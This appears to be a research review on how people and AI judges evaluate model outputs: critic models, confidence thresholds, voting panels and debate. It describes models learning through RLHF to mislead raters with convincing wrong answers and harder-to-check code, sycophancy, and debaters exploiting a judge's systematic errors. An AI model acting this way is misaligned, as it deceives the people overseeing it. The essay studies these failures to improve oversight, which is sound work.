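In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), then at OpenAI, trained a model on critiques written by people to critique summaries of short texts. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. But finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to more accurate verdicts, since a summary with one trivial flaw may still be the better of two.

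McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, so that the location of each bug was known. They trained a model, CriticGPT, on human ratings of critiques of such code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those written by human reviewers 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than the reviewers did.

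CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A judge who believes such a report may reject a correct answer, and one who investigates it wastes time. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, count this among the field's mixed results because the contractors and the model together did not outperform the model alone.

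False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a critic points out a flaw in 80% of wrong answers and invents one in 30% of right answers (both figures are made up). If half of all answers are wrong, 73% of the answers it criticises are wrong. If only 5% of all answers are wrong, that share falls to 12%. A rater who must investigate about eight criticisms to find one real error may stop investigating, especially if the false ones are written as confidently as the true one.

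The critic models of 2022 and 2024 were much weaker than current models, and a better critic should find more flaws and invent fewer. But the rater still has to tell real flaws from invented ones, and a stronger critic may describe flaws she cannot check.

### Helping the rater or handing over cases

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked when people should use such help and when the AI should decide without them. They built an AI fact-checker and used it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

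The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time on average, or 80.6% when the researchers combined several people's verdicts on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the combined human verdicts. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was significant but may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off from among those that gave the best results on the same data.

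This division of labour leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked. The AI was wrong about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those errors (calculated from the published percentages) were in sentences where it was confident. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%. If an AI deliberately gave wrong answers with high confidence, people would not review them.

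Handing over only uncertain cases may also make people more alert to the AI's errors, an advantage that Jain and colleagues do not discuss. The AI is wrong about 12% of all the sentences but nearly 40% of the ones it hands over. If people miss errors in AI verdicts because those errors are rare, they should be more alert when errors are more common. The study did not test this conjecture.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the hard sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They compared nine forms of help with no help, each with a separate group of about 72 people. Some groups saw only the fact-checker's search results, or those results with the quotations it had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict, confidence or some combination of these. One group saw two opposing cases side by side.

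Of the outputs tested, the full one, with evidence, reasoning and a verdict, helped people the most when the AI was right and harmed them the most when it was wrong. People who saw it were right about 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out. The opposing cases neither helped nor harmed, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored them.

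Only the search results with selected quotations improved overall accuracy significantly. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, which is not a significant difference. This resembles the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people who read only the source passages were misled less than those who also saw ChatGPT's verdict. An AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, and a reader who sees only the evidence may interpret it better than the AI did.

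One significant result among nine comparisons is weak evidence by itself, since it could easily be chance. The researchers ran the evidence condition again with more people, because the nine-way comparison had produced too few verdicts per sentence for combining them to help. Using these people's combined verdicts for the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the researchers compared this run with unaided verdicts from the first round, and people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the gain may come from practice rather than the evidence.

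In a third round, unaided people from the same pool, who by then had more experience, were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with the AI's confidence made them significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as raters improve. A developer who tested an assistant on new raters and then used it for a year might not notice when it started to make them less accurate.

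### Whether practice builds skill

Greater skill may not explain all of the improvement between rounds. People rated about 25 sentences per hour in the first round and about 13 in the third, averaged over groups with and without help. They may have learned to check more carefully or just spent longer on each sentence. Less able people may also have left the pool. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people and record the time they spent.

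In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed those items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. Afterwards they judged the same items again, and finally judged new ones without help.

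The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points. People who had started out wrong changed their answer 81% of the time. However, participants did not learn to do better alone. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. On the items at the beginning of each session, before any conversation, accuracy was 6.8 points lower, but this drop could easily be due to chance.

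The drop at the end of the sessions came almost entirely from fake items, while people recognised real ones about as well as before. They seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, because if they had only become readier to accept whatever they saw, they should have accepted more of the real items too.

Rani and colleagues attribute the decline at least partly to dependence on the AI or to fatigue within the session. No group judged the same items without a chatbot, so the study cannot show which of these was responsible, or whether the decline would have happened anyway as people lost interest. The results are still fairly good evidence that the conversations taught little, because three sessions of effective correction should have produced some improvement.

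The chatbot may have been a poor teacher because it was so reliable. The researchers had removed the items it misclassified in testing, so participants had little reason to check what it told them. In an exploratory analysis, people whose conversations included guiding questions did better on fake items before receiving help, and people who were given the answer at the start did worse. These are some of the many correlations the researchers examined, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

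The raters in the DeepMind study, by contrast, did all the research themselves in the first round, and even those who later had help still had to decide what the evidence showed. Doing the checking may build skill that hearing the answer does not, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. A direct test would randomly assign raters to a month of checking alone, checking with evidence from an AI, or reading an AI's verdicts, and then have them all judge new answers without help.

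## Confidence ratings and panels of judges

Practice and assistants are meant to improve each verdict. A developer can also use the same verdicts more carefully, by relying more on those the judges feel sure about, or by asking several people to judge the same answer. In its research agenda, AISI suggests giving less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. It also asks whether pooling several people's ratings would help, or letting people talk before they rate.

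### Keeping the confident verdicts

Suppose the code rater attaches a confidence from 0 to 100 to each verdict, and the developer trains only on verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. This is *selective acceptance*. Let $a$ be her accuracy over all cases, $r$ the share of her right verdicts that pass the threshold, and $w$ the share of her wrong verdicts that pass. The accuracy of the verdicts the developer keeps is

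$$\frac{ar}{ar + (1-a)w}$$

If $r$ and $w$ are equal, this equals $a$, and the developer has discarded data without any gain. The method works only if right verdicts pass more often than wrong ones, which a developer can test on questions with known answers. The rater doesn't have to be well calibrated. If she is right 75% of the time when she reports 90% confidence and 55% of the time when she reports 70%, she is overconfident, but a threshold between 70% and 90% still selects her more accurate verdicts.

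Carro and colleagues applied confidence thresholds to the verdicts of people who had read debates about unfamiliar science. Without a threshold, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased this only to 75.0% and kept just 27.6% of all verdicts. These figures imply that the higher threshold kept about 34% of the right verdicts and 18% of the wrong ones. Roughly 60 verdicts met it, so the 75.0% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

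The threshold did not make the people in this experiment better at judging. With it, the developer would discard nearly three-quarters of their verdicts, and about 56% of those discarded were right.

The discarded cases also tend to be the hard ones. Suppose the code rater is sure of her verdicts on forty short scripts and unsure about twenty programs that handle dates. If the developer drops the twenty, the remaining data will be more accurate but will include almost no examples of date handling. The reward model will still have to score explanations of date-handling code, which it will do by extrapolating from the scripts. If a finished tone went with correct answers on the scripts, the model may reward that tone on date-handling code too. Scalable oversight is supposed to help with the cases that a threshold removes, so a developer would do better to send them to an expert or a second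 judge than to drop them.

A confidence threshold also has to suit the procedure that produced the ratings. Carro and colleagues' judges became both more confident (from 58 to 68 on average) and more accurate after a debate. Those who questioned a single consultant became even more confident (from 57 to 73) but no more accurate. A threshold chosen for debates would therefore accept more verdicts after consultancy, without any reason to think them better. The same problem would arise with Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them.

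Confidence may also reflect what a judge already believed. Carro and colleagues instructed LLM judges to hold a false belief, and these judges were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A high confidence threshold would make the data from such judges worse.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three judges each choose between two answers, each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to pick the judge who is wrong, and each has probability $p^2(1-p)$. The probability that the majority is right is therefore

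$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

| Each judge's accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 87% |

A panel that decides by vote does better than a single judge if its members are right more often than not, and a larger panel does better still. If they are wrong more often than not, the panel does worse than a single judge. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the original version of this argument in 1785.

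Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because judges who read the same misleading explanation tend to make the same mistake. Three judges who always agree are no more accurate than one, and when judges agree only some of the time, the majority can be less accurate than a single judge. Suppose half of the programs are ordinary, and each judge assesses 90% of them correctly. The other half come with an explanation that fools most people, and each judge assesses only 30% of them correctly. Each judge's overall accuracy is 60%, as in the third row of the table. A majority of three is right on 97% of the ordinary programs and 22% of the others, or 59% overall, and a majority of seven is right on only 56% overall. The extra judges correct the few mistakes on the ordinary programs, but on the others they usually outvote the minority who saw through the explanation.

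A developer can check whether judges share errors by giving them questions whose answers are known. If two judges are each wrong 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 16% of the questions. If both are wrong on 30%, they share many of their errors, and adding more judges like them will help little. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* gives two conditions for combining people with language models. They should make different errors, and each should be more accurate when more confident. Both conditions held on a test in which people and models told real abstracts of neuroscience papers from altered ones. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, but the two groups erred on different abstracts.

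Even when judges' mistakes are independent, panels may be a poor way to collect training data. A developer who can collect 3,000 verdicts can get one on each of 3,000 answers, or take the majority of three on each of 1,000. Fitting a reward model to many single verdicts already averages out random mistakes, so panels partly duplicate that effect and leave the model with fewer examples. Panels are more useful when a single decision matters, such as whether to release a system.

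A developer can also give judges' votes different weights. If the judges' mistakes are independent and a judge is right with probability $p$ on a particular question, the best weight for her vote is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This is about 2.20 for a judge who is 90% likely to be right and 0.41 for one who is 60% likely, so one 90% judge should outvote five 60% judges. But the developer doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it from each judge's stated confidence. For this to work, a rating of 90 has to mean the same thing from one judge as from another. Selective acceptance with a single rater is less demanding, because her ratings only need to be in roughly the right order.

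### Pairs who share their confidence

People who talk to each other can work out some of these weights for themselves. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues had pairs of people look for a faint visual target. Each person watched a separate screen that showed two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display had six patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Both people said separately which display it was. If they disagreed, they discussed it for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer, according to *Joint perceptual decision-making*.

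When the two people were about equally good at the task, the pair did better than either alone, even if nobody told them which answers were right. When one was much better than the other, the pair did worse than its better member. Bahrami and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people communicate their confidence accurately but that the pair does not allow for differences in ability.

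*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets out the model in formulas. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two people's sensitivities. Each person reports how strongly the target stood out from the noise in her own perception, and the pair adds up the two reports. This adds the sensitivities together, but it also combines two sources of noise, which multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{2}$. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

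$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.41 together. If their sensitivities are 1 and 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, which is worse than the better person alone. The pair gains only if the weaker member is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. The weaker pair does badly because it gives the less sensitive member's reports too much weight. If it weighted each member's reports in proportion to that member's sensitivity, it would reach $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, or about 1.04, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sensitivities.

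If this carries over to arguments, a developer who pairs the code rater with an experienced programmer could get worse verdicts than the programmer would give alone. The rater might feel as sure after reading the explanation as the programmer does after reading the code. However, the programmer can point to a line of code and show the rater what it does, while people who look at a brief flash have no such evidence to show each other.

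Discussion may not even be necessary, since *Does interaction matter?* describes an earlier finding that taking the more confident person's answer can be more accurate than either member of a pair who never meet. A developer could apply this rule to ratings already on file. But according to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, the psychologist Asher Koriat found that when confidence is misleading, pairs still follow the more confident member and do worse than individuals. The same paper describes evidence that partners' confidence levels converge. If the partners differ in ability, this hides the difference, which is what the pair most needs to know.

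### Discussion in a crowd

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested how discussion affects estimates, with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each estimate. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone gave new estimates for all eight questions.

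The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates by members of the 280 groups. On questions people had not discussed, pooled second estimates were less than 3% better than pooled first ones, so the gain did not come merely from a second chance to think.

Averaging cancels much of the error when some people guess too high and others too low, but averaging more people does not help if everyone tends to guess too low. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers had less of this shared bias than the averages of their members' first estimates. Discussion also made members of the same group more alike and the groups more different from one another, so pooling answers from several groups helped. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first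 estimates.

The groups seem to have done more than share their confidence. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, including a confidence-weighted average and a rule that followed the most confident person, and the real groups beat all seven. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" highest as a description of what they had done, with an average of 7.7 out of 10. They also gave ratings between 6 and 7 to having followed whoever sounded most confident in the discussion.

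Averaging works better for numerical estimates than for verdicts. Guesses of 200 and 400 metres average to roughly the height of the Eiffel Tower, but two wrong verdicts on the same program cannot cancel out. Also, nobody in the audience had a reason to mislead the others, whereas a judge of AI arguments may have just read a case written to persuade her.

### Panels after a debate

Some theorists have proposed juries to protect against judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel with human judges. To study voting, they took people who had each already judged the same debate alone and put them into 72 groups of three. They then worked out how each group would have voted, once with equal votes and once with votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence.

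They also ran two kinds of discussion after the debate. In one, two to four people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, with a researcher there to encourage everyone to take part. In the other, one person exchanged short messages with two language models, each arguing for one of the answers. The voting figures are the share of groups that were right, and the discussion figures are the share of individuals who were right.

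| | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People who then talked to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked to two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The debate raised the groups' accuracy by 19.4 points under both voting methods, and both gains were significant. The 216 people in the groups improved by only about 13 points as individuals. Some of the groups' gain came from majority voting itself, which lowers a group's accuracy when its members are right less than half the time and raises it once they pass half. Individual accuracy was below half before the debate and above half after it.

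The results are weaker evidence that a panel beats a single judge. Across the three experiments that supplied these people, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate, calculated from the published figures. The formula predicts that three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, and the panels were right 62.5% of the time. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the panels might have no advantage. Weighted votes gave the right answer in only two more groups than equal votes, 47 instead of 45.

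Shared beliefs limited the panels, roughly in line with the derivation. Half of the groups had a majority who began with the correct general belief about the topic, and the other half had a majority who began with the mistaken one. After the debate, equal votes gave the right answer in 83.3% of the groups with a correct majority and 41.7% of those with a mistaken majority. Individuals with the mistaken belief were right about 44% of the time after a debate, so panels where they were the majority were no more accurate than they were alone. A developer who knew which judges held the mistaken belief could leave them out or balance the panels, but without an answer key nobody knows which belief is mistaken.

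Discussion among people had no benefit beyond that of the debate. About 5% of them switched to the right answer and a slightly larger share switched to the wrong one, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The small improvement among people who talked to the two models could easily be due to chance.

This is more consistent with the Buenos Aires result than it seems. There, too, a single group's answer was no better than the average of its members' first estimates, and the large gain came from pooling several groups. Carro and colleagues scored each person after the discussion and did not combine verdicts from different groups. Their judges had also all just read the same debate, so they may have had little new to tell one another. People estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower could each draw on different knowledge, such as a childhood visit or the height of another building.

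Carro and colleagues describe their multi-judge results as preliminary. They also ran panels of LLM judges, in which conformity was a problem. When three copies of the same model deliberated, a judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the dissenting judge changed its answer 54% of the time.

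## What models learn when human errors become the reward

Panels and confidence thresholds change which verdicts a developer trains on, and training then changes the answers that raters see. Most experiments on judges leave out the effect of training, because participants judge a fixed set of answers. A rater who accepts 40% of wrong answers in such an experiment may accept a larger share once a model has trained on her verdicts.

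### How approval changes the answers

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to difficult programming requests (all the figures are invented). Half of its answers are right but plain, and raters approve 60% of these. Another 40% are wrong and clumsy, and raters approve 30% of them. The other 10% are wrong but convincing, and raters approve 70% of those. In each round, the developer trains the model to imitate its approved answers. If one kind of answer has a share $s_i$ and an approval rate $a_i$, its share in the next round is

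$$s_i' = \frac{s_i a_i}{\sum_j s_j a_j}$$

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 38% |
| 3 | 71% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 52% | 65% | 70% |
| 20 | 19% | 68% | 70% |

At first, accuracy and approval rise together, because training removes the clumsy mistakes that raters usually catch. Then convincing wrong answers start to replace right ones. Approval keeps rising, so a developer who tracks only approval would think the model was still improving. Raters approve each kind of answer at the same rate throughout, but the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 38% to 70% because the mistakes they could spot have disappeared.

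*Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that when AI agents write research, optimising for human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper supports this claim with reasoning but has no experimental result for it.

Accuracy falls in the example only because raters approve convincing wrong answers more often than right ones. If they approved 55% of the convincing wrong answers instead of 70%, the model would eventually give mostly right answers, despite the raters' mistakes. Training could also lead to answers that are both right and convincing, if the model were able to produce them. The danger is greatest on questions where training can improve a model's persuasiveness more easily than its accuracy. Actual training is less direct, since developers usually train on a reward model's scores and limit how far the model moves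 from its starting point.

### Answers that agree with the user

Some of the first evidence about this process concerned *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people's preferences contribute to it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, each marked with the answer a person had preferred. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these comparisons.

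Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors of which answer won, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but a reward model can apply even a small preference to every answer it scores.

The researchers then tested whether people would choose a falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply convincing, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They were judging somebody else's mistake, which probably made it easier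 to prefer the correction.

A reward model partly trained on human preferences made similar errors. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic reply to the explained correction 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also used it to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model they had told to be sycophantic. About 75% of its choices for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a selector that always preferred truthful replies. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

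But optimising for the reward model did not always increase sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an ordinary model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand. Human preferences therefore seem to be one of several causes.

Newer evidence also links sycophancy to the later stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages. Models rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected before post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but every version tested after post-training did so. Post-training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so this result does not show that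 raters are responsible. It is also unclear how often raters would recognise sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), found that current research does not evaluate how people perceive it.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, which a preference for agreeable answers doesn't show. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they asked people to judge answers from a model before and after its training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. They saw the model's answer and an argument for it, and could consult the passage. In the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could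 run it on their own tests.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

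| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True accuracy barely increased in any of the three cases. After the reading model was trained with the task-specific reward, its evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed.

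Wen and colleagues calculated the last row only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain it. A lack of effort by evaluators does not explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained reading model argued for its wrong answers more consistently and offered more convincing support, some of it invented. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests.

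A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem. When the researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy improved and the approval of wrong answers rose much less.

The training did not use evaluators' verdicts directly, which weakens the study as a test of RLHF on live raters. The programming reward was a stand-in, chosen because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. It was a good stand-in, since it correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). The experiment therefore shows what a model learns if its raters check programs with only a few simple tests. For example, a rater who tries only 1 March and 2 March would reward a program that works on those dates but fails on 9 March and 10 March.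 Two other limitations are that the models were small by current standards and that people with more time might have caught more mistakes.

Nobody told these models to mislead anyone, whereas Liu and colleagues instructed models to add the rhetorical devices in their detective debates. This difference may matter for detection. A method that analyzes a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model from this study.

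### Showing raters the consequences

Some raters misjudge an answer because they have to predict its outcome, and the answer itself can influence their prediction. A shopper who hears that a television has every feature she wants will rate the assistant highly, and may learn only after the television arrives that it lacks one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which raters see a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

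In the main test, a chatbot had access to the features of three products, which the customer could not see. The researchers trained one version on ratings the customer gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met its requirement. A language model played the customer and supplied all the training ratings, so the training involved no human errors. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots. They rated it after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

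| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true benefit was −1 if a person bought an unsuitable product, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1 if she bought a suitable one, depending on how cheaply she could have met her need. The researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would return the product.

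Immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots, even though one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation helps even if it comes from the AI's own model of the world, provided it does not depend on what the AI told the customer. The AI then gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic, but it could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates. The method also works only when someone can simulate the consequences. A developer could run the customer-list program on sample records and show the rater which ones it kept, but there is no similar way to show the consequences of accepting a flawed theory.

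### Training against a critic

Developers could instead train a second player to expose the first player's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the verdicts instead of a human. They trained a version of Google's Gemini on hard math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They did not update the judge during training, and used the answer key only to measure the results.

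In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposed solution. Its approval rose during training, while the solutions became less accurate and its verdicts became less informative about which ones were correct. In the debate condition, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key.

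Peak accuracy differed only slightly, but after the peak, accuracy fell without a critic and held steady with one. This later difference matters more to a developer who has no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

Debate did not remove the incentive to exploit the judge, because the critic also had that incentive. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error. They think that without such limits, debate training would probably lead to judge hacking. The critic also learned to object to correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them.

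Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with that of a similar study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Neither result shows what would happen with human judges, who may notice tricks that fool an LLM judge and fall for others.

### Judge hacking in recursive debate

A debate can also fail because of where the argument ends. The prime-counting debate was recursive, meaning that it kept splitting disputed claims. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows theoretically that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win this kind of debate.

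Suppose a debater again claims 170 primes below 1,000 instead of 168, and the judge tests the final number by dividing it only by 2, 3 and 5. She classifies about 90% of the numbers below 1,000 correctly, but she mistakes the other 100, such as 49 and 77, for primes. If the debater picks its two false primes at random, she will mistake both for primes only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the opponent can challenge one that she will recognize as false. If the debater has learned to pick 49 and 77, it wins every time because she accepts both.

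The opponent could correct the judge's error by pointing out that 49 is 7 times 7, which she can check. But if the error comes from a belief she won't give up, the opponent may have no reply that persuades her.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Suppose three judges test whether a number is prime by dividing it by every prime up to 31, except that the first always skips 7, the second skips 11 and the third skips 13. The first judge will mistake 49 for a prime, but at most one judge is wrong about any number below 1,000, so the majority is always right. With human judges, nobody knows exactly what each one misses, and a trained debater might find an argument that fools two of them for different reasons.

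This part of the argument is also theoretical. In the panel experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained against the panel. The experiments therefore measured how panels do on average, whereas Voudouris and colleagues argue that the important measure is how panels do in the worst case among the claims a dishonest debater could choose.

### Measuring errors under optimisation

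Raters' average error in a laboratory study limits their error after training only if the trained model's answers resemble those in the study. Training breaks this condition because it searches for answers that raters approve of. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 fools a rater completely. If she judges 300 wrong answers in a study, there is a 74% chance that none of them will fool her completely. But if a developer generates 4,096 wrong answers and keeps the one she rates highest, there is about a 98% chance that it will.

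*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports two training runs in which, by steps 101 to 150, an LLM judge accepted at least 99.9% of complete wrong answers. But optimisation does not always favour the wrong side. Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters made an LLM judge more accurate. Only an experiment can settle whether human judges would stay accurate against trained debaters.

An experiment on what models learn from human errors would need questions with an answer key hidden from the raters and not used in training. Researchers would collect verdicts from people, train a model on them, and save copies at several points in training. New raters would then judge answers from each copy without knowing which copy produced them. The researchers would plot four measures against the amount of training: accuracy, approval, and the shares of right and wrong answers that raters rejected.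 Wen and colleagues measured most of these, but at only two points, and they used stand-ins for the human raters during training.

The experiment would also need a second model trained on the answer key, to separate the effect of flawed verdicts from the effect of training itself. The researchers would have to train both debaters to test debate, since an untrained opponent might miss flaws that a trained one would find. Another group of raters could supply new verdicts throughout training, because people who see the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it.

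The researchers would need about 390 verdicts on wrong answers from each copy of the model they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that raters approve. They would need more if each rater gave many of the verdicts. Besides measuring the average, they would need to show new raters the wrong answers that the reward model scores highest. Even then, they would find only the weaknesses that this model had learned to exploit with this much training.
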